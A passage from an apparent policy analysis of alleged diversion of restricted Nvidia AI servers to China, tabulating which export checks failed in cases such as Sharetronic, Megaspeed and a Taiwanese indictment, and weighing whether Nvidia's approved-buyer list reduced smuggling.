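### Cases by the check that failed

Individual cases say little about volume, but they do show where the checks break down.

Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether restricted hardware got through to Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI hardware. Invoices in Chinese tax records list 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers that it sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025 for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, which cites Bloomberg. That is about $299,000 per server. The invoices don't name the chips, but every chip that the makers list for these models needed a licence for China at the time. The models are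 also too new for Sharetronic to have stockpiled them before the controls began.

Sharetronic says all its equipment came from "legal and compliant channels" but won't name its suppliers. Dell has no record of the alleged sales. Nvidia had made one of Sharetronic's joint ventures an official partner, and says the venture would need licences from both governments to acquire H200 servers. The invoices are strong evidence that restricted servers were in Chinese possession, though not that Sharetronic broke American law. No one can tell which check failed until someone matches the serial numbers to an original buyer.

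The doubts about Megaspeed come from a count made after delivery. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. C4ADS adds that the company has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China, which a seller should have tried to clarify before the first delivery.

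Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 in a case involving several of the checks. According to 财经杂志's summary of the charges, a company posed as the end user of Supermicro servers with help from insiders at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary. In a rare official description of the approval process, the prosecutors said that buyers must get on to Nvidia's white list and supply an end-use statement, and that an order of eight or more servers requires a site inspection. These rules are stricter than many of the published ones, but they depend on staff applying them honestly.

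| Check | Case | How it allegedly failed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Two Nvidia customers in California | They turned out to have Chinese owners | Press investigation; a sale inside the United States may not need a licence |
| End-use statement | Aperia and Li Ming, about 15,600 chips | Server makers accepted false answers | Awaiting trial |
| Site inspection by Nvidia | An order for 2,400 H100s that a broker called William arranged | The inspection apparently didn't stop the sale | Broker's account to reporters |
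| Approval and inspection | The Taiwan case | Insiders helped the buyer through | Nine people indicted |
| Audit after delivery | Supermicro | Replicas stood in for the servers | One guilty plea, one trial due |
| Count after delivery | Megaspeed, up to 50,000 chips | It found a gap, but only afterwards | Under investigation |
| Unknown | Sharetronic, 308 servers | Nobody has traced the supply | Company denies wrongdoing |

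The information on the California companies comes from CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, and the chip counts for Aperia, Li Ming and William come from Epoch AI. The list overrepresents large and clumsy schemes because those are the ones prosecutors and reporters find.

### Has the approved buyer list made a difference?

Nvidia's cut to its list became public in July 2026. The volume estimates all end before then, so they can't show its effect. The CNAS figure covers 2024, Epoch AI's estimates run through the end of 2025, and the university purchases that C4ADS found end in January 2026.

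The best evidence that the list had an effect is the price of a B300 server in China, which rose from about $1.1 million in June to $2.5 million by 10 October, before the November rules could have had any effect. The lawful price also rose, from the $400,000 Kuai Keji gave in June to about $550,000, but the Chinese price went from under three times the lawful price to about four and a half times.

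Several other things happened in the same months, though. The price was already climbing before July. In June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and attributed this to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. BIS had confirmed at the end of May that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence, and the Taiwanese indictments came in August. In September, Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that Nvidia had resumed small, licensed shipments to China, which if anything would have eased the shortage slightly. Demand for computing power was growing throughout.

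财经杂志 reports that the intermediaries supplying the Chinese market get their B300s through companies on the white list. If so, the July cut may have reduced the number of suppliers and let the rest charge more.

Most of the data that would settle the question exists, but in separate places. The most useful would be the serial numbers of servers found in China, matched to each server's first buyer and delivery date. If servers delivered after July turn up there much less often than earlier servers did at the same age, the list is probably working. The delivery date matters because servers sold in the spring could keep turning up for a year or more. A simple count of new cases would be misleading because better detection also increases the count.

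Investigators would also need to compare diversion through the countries that Nvidia reviewed with diversion through their neighbours. Suppose they traced 100 diverted servers a month to Singapore, Malaysia and Japan before July, and 50 a month to the rest of the region. If the figures afterwards were 40 and 50, the list probably reduced diversion, but if they were 40 and 110, the smugglers had moved to neighbouring countries.

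Nvidia could publish a third measure without naming any customer. It could inspect approved buyers chosen at random and report the share of their servers it failed to find. A share of 1 per cent would justify much of the trouble that honest neoclouds went through in July, while 20 per cent would suggest that Nvidia had approved the wrong companies.

CNAS recommended in 2025 that BIS require notice of every export, reexport and change of ownership of these chips. The licences and monthly reports under the November 2026 rule partly meet that recommendation in the five countries the rule names. They don't cover Japan, where Nvidia also cut its list and BIS still has no record of most sales.
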